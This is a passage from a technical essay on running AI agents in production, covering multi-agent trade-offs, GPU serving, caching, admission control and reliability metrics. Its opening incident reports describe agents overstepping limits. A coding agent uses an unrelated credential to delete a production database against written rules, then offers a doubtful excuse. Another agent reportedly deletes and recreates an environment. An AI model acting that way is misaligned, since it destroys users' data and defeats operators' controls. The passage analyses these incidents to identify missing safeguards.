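2. It looked for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for managing web domains.
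3. It used this credential to tell Railway to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

The agent broke written rules against destructive commands. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

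Any of several missing controls would have prevented or limited the damage. A narrower credential could not have deleted the volume, and keeping production credentials out of the test environment would have prevented the agent from finding one there. Railway already imposed a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website, but not on those made through its API. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since added the delay to the API.

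Crane and Railway disagree about credentials and backups. Crane writes that every Railway credential has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. The project credentials Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work but not in which operations they allow, so one made for production domains might still have been able to delete the volume. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Railway says it keeps separate disaster backups and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The later recovery of the data, also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, supports Railway on this point. Still, PocketOS's customers had to work without three months of bookings for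 more than a day.

In December 2025, an outage of about 13 hours affected AWS Cost Explorer, Amazon's tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says this claim is entirely false.

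The dispute continued in March 2026. According to press reports summarized by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

The two sides agree that a control was missing, though they disagree about whether to blame the agent. According to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

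## When adding agents to a task helps and when it hurts

Votes and checks use extra model calls on the same piece of work. An operator can also use extra calls to divide the work among more agents. Suppose a company asks the airline to refund 40 business trips after a storm. A single agent would handle them one at a time, and by the last trip its context would hold the records of the other 39. With an orchestrator and 40 workers, each worker's context would hold only one trip's records, and all the workers could run at once. But each worker would have only the information in the orchestrator's message, and tokens used for messages couldn't be used to work out refunds.

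Several agents can finish a task sooner than one if its parts don't depend on each other. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) calculates the speedup by dividing the total time for all the parts by the sum of the time for the longest part and the time needed to assign the work and combine the results. Three eight-minute parts with two minutes of coordination take 10 minutes instead of 24, which is 2.4 times as fast. When each part needs the result of the previous one, the agents have to take turns. In Banu's example, fixing a bug takes three steps of 100 tokens each. Splitting the steps among three agents adds 45 tokens for each of the two handoffs, which raises the total from 300 tokens to 390.

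### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* models the effect on accuracy for a chain of agents that each do one step and pass on a summary. Suppose every step adds k tokens to a single agent's context, and every token of context adds λ to the error of a step. (The model measures error as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which is close to the error rate when errors are rare.) A fresh agent avoids the growing history, but it has to read a summary of s tokens and pays the handoff tax h. Over the steps after the first, the single agent carries on average kL/2 − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, where L is the number of steps. Dividing the task therefore pays when

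λ(kL/2 − s) > h, which means L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With k = 400 tokens per step, a 300-token summary, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the limit is 21.5 steps, so a single agent is better for tasks of up to 21 steps and the chain is better for longer ones. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here. If a longer context doesn't lower accuracy at all, λ is zero and the single agent is always better.

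In a test of this, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, had to keep the running balance of a ledger in which some entries referred to earlier ones. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. The table shows how often the final balance was right.

| Transactions | One agent | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
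| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The model had predicted a break-even point of about 10 transactions from separate measurements of λ and h, but the researchers ran no ledgers that short. At 20 transactions, the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100, it generated about as many tokens as the single agent but read only a tenth as many, because no agent in the chain had to reread a long history.

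The same model behaved differently when the extra context was irrelevant. With up to 63,000 tokens of padding before an arithmetic problem, the share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, so a fresh context would not have reduced wrong answers. But the share of replies that left out the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Whether dividing a task helps can therefore depend on which mistakes the operator counts.

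A fresh context doesn't require a second agent. If the harness clears one agent's context every five transactions and keeps a note of the balance, the model treats the result the same as a chain of agents. An operator who wants cleaner contexts can try this before adding agents.

Much of the apparent benefit of teams also comes from using more tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, the single agent matched or outperformed the teams in all three model families, unless its ability to use its context was badly degraded. Separate roles may not need separate agents. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent choosing from a library of skills performed nearly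 as well as a team while using far fewer tokens. The agent chose less well once the library passed a certain size, mainly because some skills were similar, but arranging them in a hierarchy helped.

### A comparison across six benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested the trade-off on a wider range of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools. The paper's latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an architecture. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams were independent, centralized, decentralized (peer-to-peer) or hybrid, and the first three kinds had three workers each. An aggregator joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing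 them or taking a vote. Centralized teams worked for up to five rounds, and decentralized teams debated for three.

The next table gives each team's average score relative to the single agent's. On Finance Agent, for example, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
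| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Judging from the traces, the results seem to differ so much because only some tasks divide into useful parallel work. A financial question splits into news about regulation, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can study at the same time. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the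 inventory.

Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score and report that teams help when the score is below 0.40. But the score is based partly on how badly teams did on the benchmark, so it can't predict whether they will help. The 0.40 cutoff also doesn't fit the results well. Teams had by far the largest gains on Finance Agent, which has a complexity score of 0.407, and every kind of team did worse on average than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, which has a score of 0.255.

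### Coordination overhead

Averaged over all six benchmarks, the extra agents gained almost nothing.

| Architecture | Success rate | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

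Overhead is the number of extra reasoning turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. The hybrid team took 44.3 turns and the single agent took 7.2, so the hybrid team's overhead was 515%. Hybrid teams also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each agent in a larger team would have fewer tokens. Their efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hybrid team, although their success rates were nearly equal, which implies that the hybrid team used almost five times as many tokens. If so, the teams did badly on PlanCraft despite using more tokens, and some of their advantage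 on Finance Agent may come from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work.

### What the error amplification factor measures

The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team of independent agents could fail at most 1.9 times as often. The factor of 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The latest version of the paper distinguishes two factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and it lies between about 1.1 and 1.3. The figures in the table are trace-level factors, which are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in traces. The trace-level factor has no upper limit because one mistake can cause any amount of extra work.

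For a simple case, Banu derives a limit on the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. If each of n agents does a separate part of a task and is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the whole is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is never more than np, so the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. With three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, the result is wrong 27.1% of the time, a factor of 2.71. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes lowers the factor to 1.43. Banu finds the ranking of Kim and colleagues' figures consistent with the benefit of a reviewer, but warns against treating the figures as estimates from this formula.

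It is unclear what the trace-level factor means for independent agents, which have the highest factor even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them. The factor also does little to explain performance. In the equation Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, it had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66), although its interaction with the single agent's accuracy was significant. Each of the five architectures also has only one value for the factor, for overhead and for each of the other coordination measures, so it is hard to tell from a regression which of these differences matters.

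The full equation has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variance in success rates in cross-validation, which tests it on results not used to fit it. A simpler equation with four parameters, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The paper's first version, which covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks, reported 51%.

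### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that more agents bring little or negative return once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive this from two terms of the equation, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The second number is no longer significant after a correction for testing many effects at once (p = 0.084), or after one that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

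The paper still calls saturation its most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both corrections is the one for the single agent's accuracy alone. That coefficient shows that configurations tend to score higher when the single agent does well, which doesn't establish that adding agents to a good single agent hurts.

The raw scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench support the threshold more directly. Across the 16 cases (eight models on two benchmarks), the best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the other seven. Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold fits 94% of these cases. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single one by luck. The pattern is weaker but still present when the four teams' scores are averaged, with the average beating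 the single agent in six of the nine low-scoring cases and none of the other seven.

The threshold applies to accuracy on a particular kind of task, so more tasks cross it as models improve. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than most in the study, solved 80% of the SWE-bench problems working alone, and no team of its copies did better. By this rule, the airline should leave ordinary refunds to one agent if that agent already gets 95% of them right. But the study has no benchmark on which single agents average close to 95%, so it can't show whether a team would correct the few remaining mistakes or add more.

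One result contradicts the threshold as a general rule. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 had to work through many investors' transactions inside long price tables. A vote among several of its answers scored 57.0 and cost $478. Experts then designed a system that used two agents for each investor, one to extract the data and one to calculate, with ordinary code directing the work. This system scored 96.5 and cost $555. Frameworks that design their own teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task and cost two to five times as much as the vote.

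The experts' design barely changed GPT-4o's result, which went from 22.1 to 22.6. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* attributes this to the model's high error rate even on short inputs, which a fresh context can't reduce. An operator should therefore look at why the single agent fails. A team may help if the agent handles each part of the task correctly on its own but makes mistakes when given all the parts together. If it also gets the separate parts wrong, the operator needs a better model or better instructions.

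### Predicting the best architecture

Kim and colleagues report that their equation picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. But the held-out configurations used the same benchmarks as the rest, so the equation had already been fitted to other models' results on Finance Agent and PlanCraft. An operator with a new kind of task would not have this large advantage. The equation also had difficulty predicting success rates when the researchers left a whole benchmark out of the fitting.

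The equation did worse in a test on three newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with a success rate of 56% each. Hybrid teams actually scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best for every model, with 48% to 50%. The predictions for those two kinds of team were much closer to their actual scores. The best teams did beat the single agents, which scored between 34% and 45%.

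How poorly independent agents perform may also depend on how a system combines their work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6, without web search, on 100 prediction-market questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
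|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three independent agents | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Agents that revise until they agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

Independent agents did about as well as the orchestrated team for a third of the cost. No pairwise difference was significant in the standard tests, and the researchers estimate that confirming the smaller gaps would take 1,500 to 2,000 questions. The comparison didn't include a single agent, so it doesn't establish whether any team was worth using instead of one agent. Forecasts are also much easier to combine than three separate attempts at a web search or a plan, because each forecast is one number.

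### Larger teams

Most of Kim and colleagues' results concern three workers. They fitted a formula for how the number of turns T grows with the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and the paper infers that teams on a fixed budget hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents. But the formula is based on averages for the five architectures, and the pattern of communication matters at least as much as the number of agents. The formula gives about 24 turns for any team of three, but three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1.

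The paper's own test with up to nine agents doesn't show a limit at four agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, gained less from additional agents, and its centralized teams showed diminishing returns beyond five.

Bigger teams can use far more tokens. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its research system, in which several agents investigate a question together and use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents on token use, because a single agent that searches and reads for many steps also uses more tokens than a chat. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same token budget as the team.

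Small losses at each handoff add up in a long chain of agents. If each handoff has a loss of h, a chain of L agents succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L−1)h), however accurate the agents are. With h = 0.001, a chain of a thousand agents succeeds at most 37% of the time. For a chain of a million agents to have the same limit, h must be 0.000001. MAKER avoided this loss by passing on the puzzle's exact state at every move.

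Mixing strong and weak models to save money can also hurt performance. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. If an operator must mix models, the workers should get the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers under a Sonnet 3.7 orchestrator scored 42%, while the reverse arrangement scored 37%. The pattern was the same for GPT-5 and Gemini models.

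The 40 refunds suit a large team of agents because the trips are mostly independent and each involves little state. Ordinary code can give every worker one booking and the whole policy, then collect the amounts, so no model has to write a summary. But a worker that sees only one booking can't notice that two trips were on the same ticket, so the code has to compare ticket numbers before the airline pays anything.

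## Serving many agent sessions at once

When thousands of customers open refund chats in the same hour after a storm, their agents compete for the same GPUs, the chips that run the models. Most chat requests are short, but an agent session (one user's whole exchange with an agent) can involve dozens of model calls that each depend on the one before, with pauses while tools run.

The harness also resends the session's history at every step, which increases the total number of input tokens. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, input tokens over the session, of which only 100,000 are new.

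Long sessions overlap. By Little's law, the average number of sessions in progress in a steady state is

L = λW

where λ is the rate at which sessions start and W is their average duration. Five sessions per second lasting ten minutes each mean 5 × 600 = 3,000 in progress. If the service slows down and sessions take 15 minutes, there are 4,500 in progress, although customers are arriving no faster.

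More calls also make a delay more likely. If 1% of calls are slow, the probability that a 50-call session includes at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In a typical step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214 tokens. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. The developers were using the agents for research, and a customer service chat about a refund would have a much shorter context.

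### The key-value cache

A model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it reads, and it needs them again for each later token. The key-value cache stores these results so that the next call has to process only the new text. A call can reuse the stored results only up to the first token that differs from the earlier call.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* that applications that only add to their history read up to 99% of their input from the cache, while one that rearranged its context at each turn read 1% or less. A harness should therefore put the policy and tool descriptions first, leave them unchanged, and add anything that varies, such as the current time, at the end.

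Caching makes input much cheaper. Zhu and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's prices per million tokens as $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 for input that the provider also stores for five minutes, and $0.50 for input read from the cache. At these prices, the input for the 50-step session costs $12.75 without a cache and about $1.85 with one, of which $0.63 is for new tokens and $1.23 for rereading old ones. Even with caching, rereading accounted for 59.5% of the estimated cost of the recorded sessions, compared with 11.2% for output.

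Pauses can undo this saving. Chang and colleagues examined one day of a coding service in which cached text expired after five minutes. Most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes, and 59.4% of the 35,037 sessions lost their cache at least once. Reprocessing the lost text accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost. In the 50-step example, if the cache expires once after step 25, the model has to process 50,000 tokens again, which adds about $0.29.

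A harness can also shorten the history, but this took 156 seconds on average in the same service. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a faster method, deleting parts of the cache directly. A rule that dropped old tool results raised output throughput by a factor of 1.18 and reduced 95th-percentile latency by a factor of 1.51, but the agent could no longer use those results.

### When a session pauses for a tool

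The cache takes up scarce GPU memory. Chang and colleagues measured a cache of up to 11 GB for one coding session with a large model, and 3,000 sessions of that size would need 33 TB. While a tool runs, the serving software can do one of three things with the session's cache.

| Choice | During the pause | When the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in GPU memory | Other sessions can't use that memory | The session continues at once |
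| Move it to ordinary memory or disk | GPU memory is free | The session waits for free memory, then copies the cache back |
| Drop it | GPU memory is free | The session waits for free memory, then the model reprocesses the history |

Many systems drop the cache that has gone unused the longest. *CacheWise* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't account for how soon a tool will return, so it can discard a cache that a session needs half a second later.

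The serving system described by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuum*, keeps each cache for a limited time. It chooses the limit τ that maximizes

P(τ) × (ηT + R) − τ

P(τ) is the share of past calls to the same tool that finished within τ seconds. R is the time needed to reload or recompute the cache, and T is the average time a returning session waits for free memory. The factor η is 1 if all sessions make the same number of calls and 0 if the number of calls made so far doesn't help predict how many remain. The final τ is the penalty for blocking the memory.

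Suppose 90% of booking lookups take one second and the rest take a minute, with R = 2, T = 4 and η = 1. The value of keeping the cache is 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 seconds if it is kept for one second and 6 − 60 = −54 seconds if it is kept for a minute, so Continuum would drop it after one second. Earlier systems counted only R, so they often moved or dropped a cache that was quick to reload, even when the session then had to wait in a queue at every step.

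### Scheduling whole tasks

Serving software usually handles model calls in the order they arrive, regardless of which task they belong to. A refund chat that needs two more short calls can therefore wait behind a coding agent that needs hundreds, a problem known as head-of-line blocking.

*Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheduler that adds up the model time each task has already used and favors the tasks that have used least. Short tasks finish sooner, and the scheduler needs no advance estimate of task length. If a task has waited too long relative to the time it has run, its next call moves to the front. Autellix also sends a task's long calls to the machine that holds the task's cache, and spreads calls of up to 2,048 tokens over the least busy machines.

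On recorded chats, function-calling tasks and tree searches, Autellix handled 4 to 15 times as many tasks as vLLM, a widely used serving program, at the same delay per token. But this version of vLLM did not reuse cached text between calls. Autellix handled at most about twice as many tasks as a version with that reuse and other standard improvements.

Continuum serves tasks in order of arrival, and a task keeps its place through all its calls. Li and colleagues compared it with vLLM, Autellix and other systems by replaying coding and web-search tasks that GPT-5 had carried out. Continuum reduced average delay by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.10 to 3.22. Autellix did poorly on the coding tasks because it treats a task that has run for a long time as far from finished. The coding tasks took about 11 calls each, with little variation, so the ones that had run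 longest were usually nearly done.

Li and colleagues also ran a live coding agent on 500 tasks, where Continuum reduced delay by a factor of up to 8.18. More tasks also succeeded with Continuum, because the benchmark stopped any task still running after 15 minutes and counted it as a failure, so delay alone could make a task fail.

### Surges and admission control

A short surge in new sessions can leave a service slow long after the surge ends. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on two GPUs at 3.3 new sessions per minute, which the system handled easily, then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. Of the sessions that arrived in the hour after the surge, only 17 finished in acceptable time, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. The typical wait for a model's first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds.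 After a smaller surge of 33%, the service recovered within twenty minutes.

Little's law explains the trap:

1. The surge adds sessions, whose caches no longer all fit in memory.
2. The model has to reprocess discarded text, so every call takes longer.
3. Sessions last longer, so more of them are in progress at the usual rate of arrival.
4. The additional sessions need more cache, and the cycle repeats.

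In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues ended all the sessions that had arrived in a burst, and the service recovered within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish normally, the service stayed slow. In simulations of a larger surge on a four-GPU system, cutting arrivals to 80% below their pre-surge level restored the service in every run, but a 60% cut never did. Processor use and queue length gave little warning because both looked healthy before the surge, so operators should also monitor the share of input that comes from the cache.

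Admission control prevents the trap by making new sessions wait before their first call. The limit has to count sessions that are waiting for a tool, because they will soon need their caches again. If the cache holds a million tokens and each refund chat grows to 20,000, the service can admit 50 chats. A coding session that will reach 100,000 tokens takes the place of five chats.

Lu and colleagues' system, BASIN, works this way. It also stores caches in memory that the GPUs generating text aren't using, and turns sessions away if the overload persists. On four GPUs with surges of five times the normal load, a prototype completed 1.20 to 1.70 times as many sessions in acceptable time as Continuum, and 2.35 to 3.59 times as many as a system that only adds cheaper memory for the cache. In the three tests on one set of coding tasks, new sessions typically waited at most 18 seconds, compared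 with three to six minutes under Continuum. The prototype did not predict how large each session would become, and Lu and colleagues tested that prediction only in simulation.

A limit that is too strict just moves the delay to the entrance. In the same three tests, another system with admission limits kept its cache working well, but new sessions typically waited 26 to 39 minutes. The time needed to clear a queue is

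(sessions waiting) / (completion rate − arrival rate)

With 600 customers waiting and 20 sessions finishing per minute, the queue clears in one hour if 10 new customers arrive per minute and in five hours if 18 arrive. If arrivals stay above the completion rate, the airline has to add capacity or send some customers to its web form.

### Fairness and shared limits

Keeping some sessions' caches in memory can leave other sessions waiting. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure this effect by slowdown, which is the time a session spends waiting for and running on the model, divided by the time it would need if it had the model to itself. A 60-second wait gives a 30-second session a slowdown of 3, but a ten-minute session a slowdown of only 1.1. To separate unfairness from general overload, they also calculate a normalized slowdown, which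 compares the service each session received with what it would have received from an equal share of the machines. A value of 1 means the session received its fair share.

In a test with 100 recorded Copilot agents, keeping caches during tool calls lowered the median normalized slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. Continuum showed the same trade-off. Its throughput was 1.5 and 3.5 times that of first-come, first-served scheduling on two sets of real traces, but its 99th-percentile slowdown rose from about 3 at light load to more than 20 at heavy load. Continuum's own tests mainly measured average delay, which can hide such increases in 99th-percentile slowdown.

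Lee and colleagues' system, Duru, gives priority to the sessions furthest behind their fair share, and admits a badly delayed session even when memory is nominally full. On traces from Copilot, *TraceLab* and a third collection, it reduced the 99th-percentile normalized slowdown by 44.4% on average, while achieving 92% to 127% of the throughput of leading systems. As with BASIN, the system's designers also configured the systems it was compared with, so an operator should repeat the comparison on its own traffic.

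An airline that buys model access from a provider can decide how its own agents share a rate limit, even though it can't change the provider's scheduler. Suppose 20,000 refund chats arrive over five hours, and each makes ten calls totaling 110,000 input tokens. Together they use about 7.3 million tokens per minute. Twelve coding agents that each make four calls a minute, with 150,000 tokens of context per call, use almost as much. If both services share one limit and the provider counts cached tokens toward it, a few programmers could block refunds for thousands of customers.

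The airline can give each service its own share of the limit and hold excess calls in one queue. This also avoids the retry storms that start when each agent hits the limit and retries on its own. Providers also sell different levels of service, which Lee and colleagues list as ranging from reserved and priority capacity to discounted batch processing. The airline could use reserved or priority capacity for refunds and batch processing for overnight reports.

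Tools have their own limits, and reusing their results reduces the number of calls. In one search service that Chang and colleagues studied, 27% of distinct queries occurred more than once and accounted for 67.3% of all search calls. The airline could reuse a result about baggage rules, but not one about a flight's status, which may have changed.

### Starting and pausing sandboxes

Agents that run code need a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The typical sandbox in Chang and colleagues' tests used at most 0.8 GB of memory, but one reached 28 GB while compiling and testing software. At 0.8 GB each, 3,000 sandboxes need 2.4 terabytes, and the operator has to keep spare memory for the occasional very large one. Sandboxes also slow each other down. When eight of them shared 128 processor cores, a task took 66 seconds on average, compared with 54 seconds when each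 sandbox had 16 cores to itself.

Most of these sandboxes are idle at any moment. The median coding session in the production data was active for only 20% of its lifetime. If that held for all 3,000 sessions, about 600 sandboxes would be working at once, and the operator could save the others to disk until their sessions resumed. Chang and colleagues tried this method and cut memory use by a factor of 4.6.

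Pausing a sandbox is worthwhile only if it restarts quickly. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured restore times of 0.42 and 0.64 seconds for two systems that save a running sandbox, compared with 14.2 seconds for copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier commands. New sandboxes can also start from a saved copy, and *Readie* (2026) found that they were ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But in 30.8% of the sessions it studied, the agent loaded new software packages after its first turn, so a copy prepared in advance won't always contain everything the agent needs.

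### Counting only correct work

Calls per second and tokens per second can rise while the service gets worse, because failed tasks and repeated work use tokens too. BASIN's measure is stricter, since it counts only sessions that finish within four times their ideal duration and generate text fast enough. But Lu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, so even this measure can't show whether the agents' work was correct. Three measures can, provided that someone checks the results:

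- **Successful tasks per hour** counts only tasks with a correct result. A service that finishes 1,000 refunds an hour with 95% correct achieves 950. If heavier load raises the total to 1,200 but lowers accuracy to 75%, it achieves 900.
- **Time to completion at the 95th percentile** is the time within which 95% of all tasks are correctly finished, including time spent in queues. Failed tasks count as never finishing, so a service that gets only 90% right has no such time and has to report a lower percentile.
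- **Cost per successful task** is all spending, including failed runs, tools, sandboxes and checks, divided by the number of successes.

An operator can find a service's capacity by raising the load until successful tasks per hour stop increasing or completion time exceeds its target. The test should start new sessions at a steady rate, but each session should wait for one call to finish before sending the next. A test that sends independent calls can't reproduce the overload that can persist after a surge.

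A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per success. The example below uses the cached-input prices that Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The step counts and success rates are invented. The example assumes that each step adds 2,000 tokens, and it excludes output costs.

| | Dearer model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million new tokens | $6.25 | $3.75 |
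| Price per million reread tokens | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Steps per run | 50 | 80 |
| New tokens | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Reread tokens | 2.45 million | 6.32 million |
| Cost per run | $1.85 | $2.50 |
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Cost per success | $2.31 | $4.16 |

The cheaper model's tokens cost 40% less, but its runs cost more because it takes more steps, and the amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps. If it needed only 50 steps, each run would cost $1.11 and each success $1.85, less than with the more expensive model.

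Failures usually cost something to put right. If a run costs c, succeeds with probability s and costs f to repair when it fails, the cost per success is

(c + (1 − s)f) / s

Even when both models take 50 steps, the more expensive one is the better choice if a failure costs more than about $1.11 to repair, which is less than a few minutes of a staff member's time would cost.

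## Measuring reliability before release

The cost per success depends on how often the agent succeeds, which the airline has to estimate before it lets the agent handle real refunds. The usual method is to run the agent once on each of a set of test tasks and report the average success rate. But agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two refund agents both score 80%, but agent A succeeds four times in five on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. The airline can release agent B once it knows which requests to send to people instead, but agent A might fail on any refund.

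Repeated runs separate the two agents. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Here pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
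| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Researchers first used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for programs written by models, where a test suite can pick out a working program. In 2024, *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for customer service, where no test picks out the good attempt and every customer with the same request should get the same correct result. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) summarizes *τ-bench* as finding that an agent that succeeded in 60% of single runs could succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks. Pass@1 still describes the chance of success for a customer who asks once, but an airline using the agent needs pass^k to know whether a request that worked in testing will keep working.

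*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives formulas for estimating both measures from m runs of a task, of which c succeeded. For pass^k, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8^5 instead would give 33%. That method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

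A benchmark's average success rate is also not enough to calculate pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent called DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4% of software-repair tasks in a single run. Raising that average to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the actual figure was 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, so its success on many other tasks varied from run to run.

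### Twelve metrics

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one aspect of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
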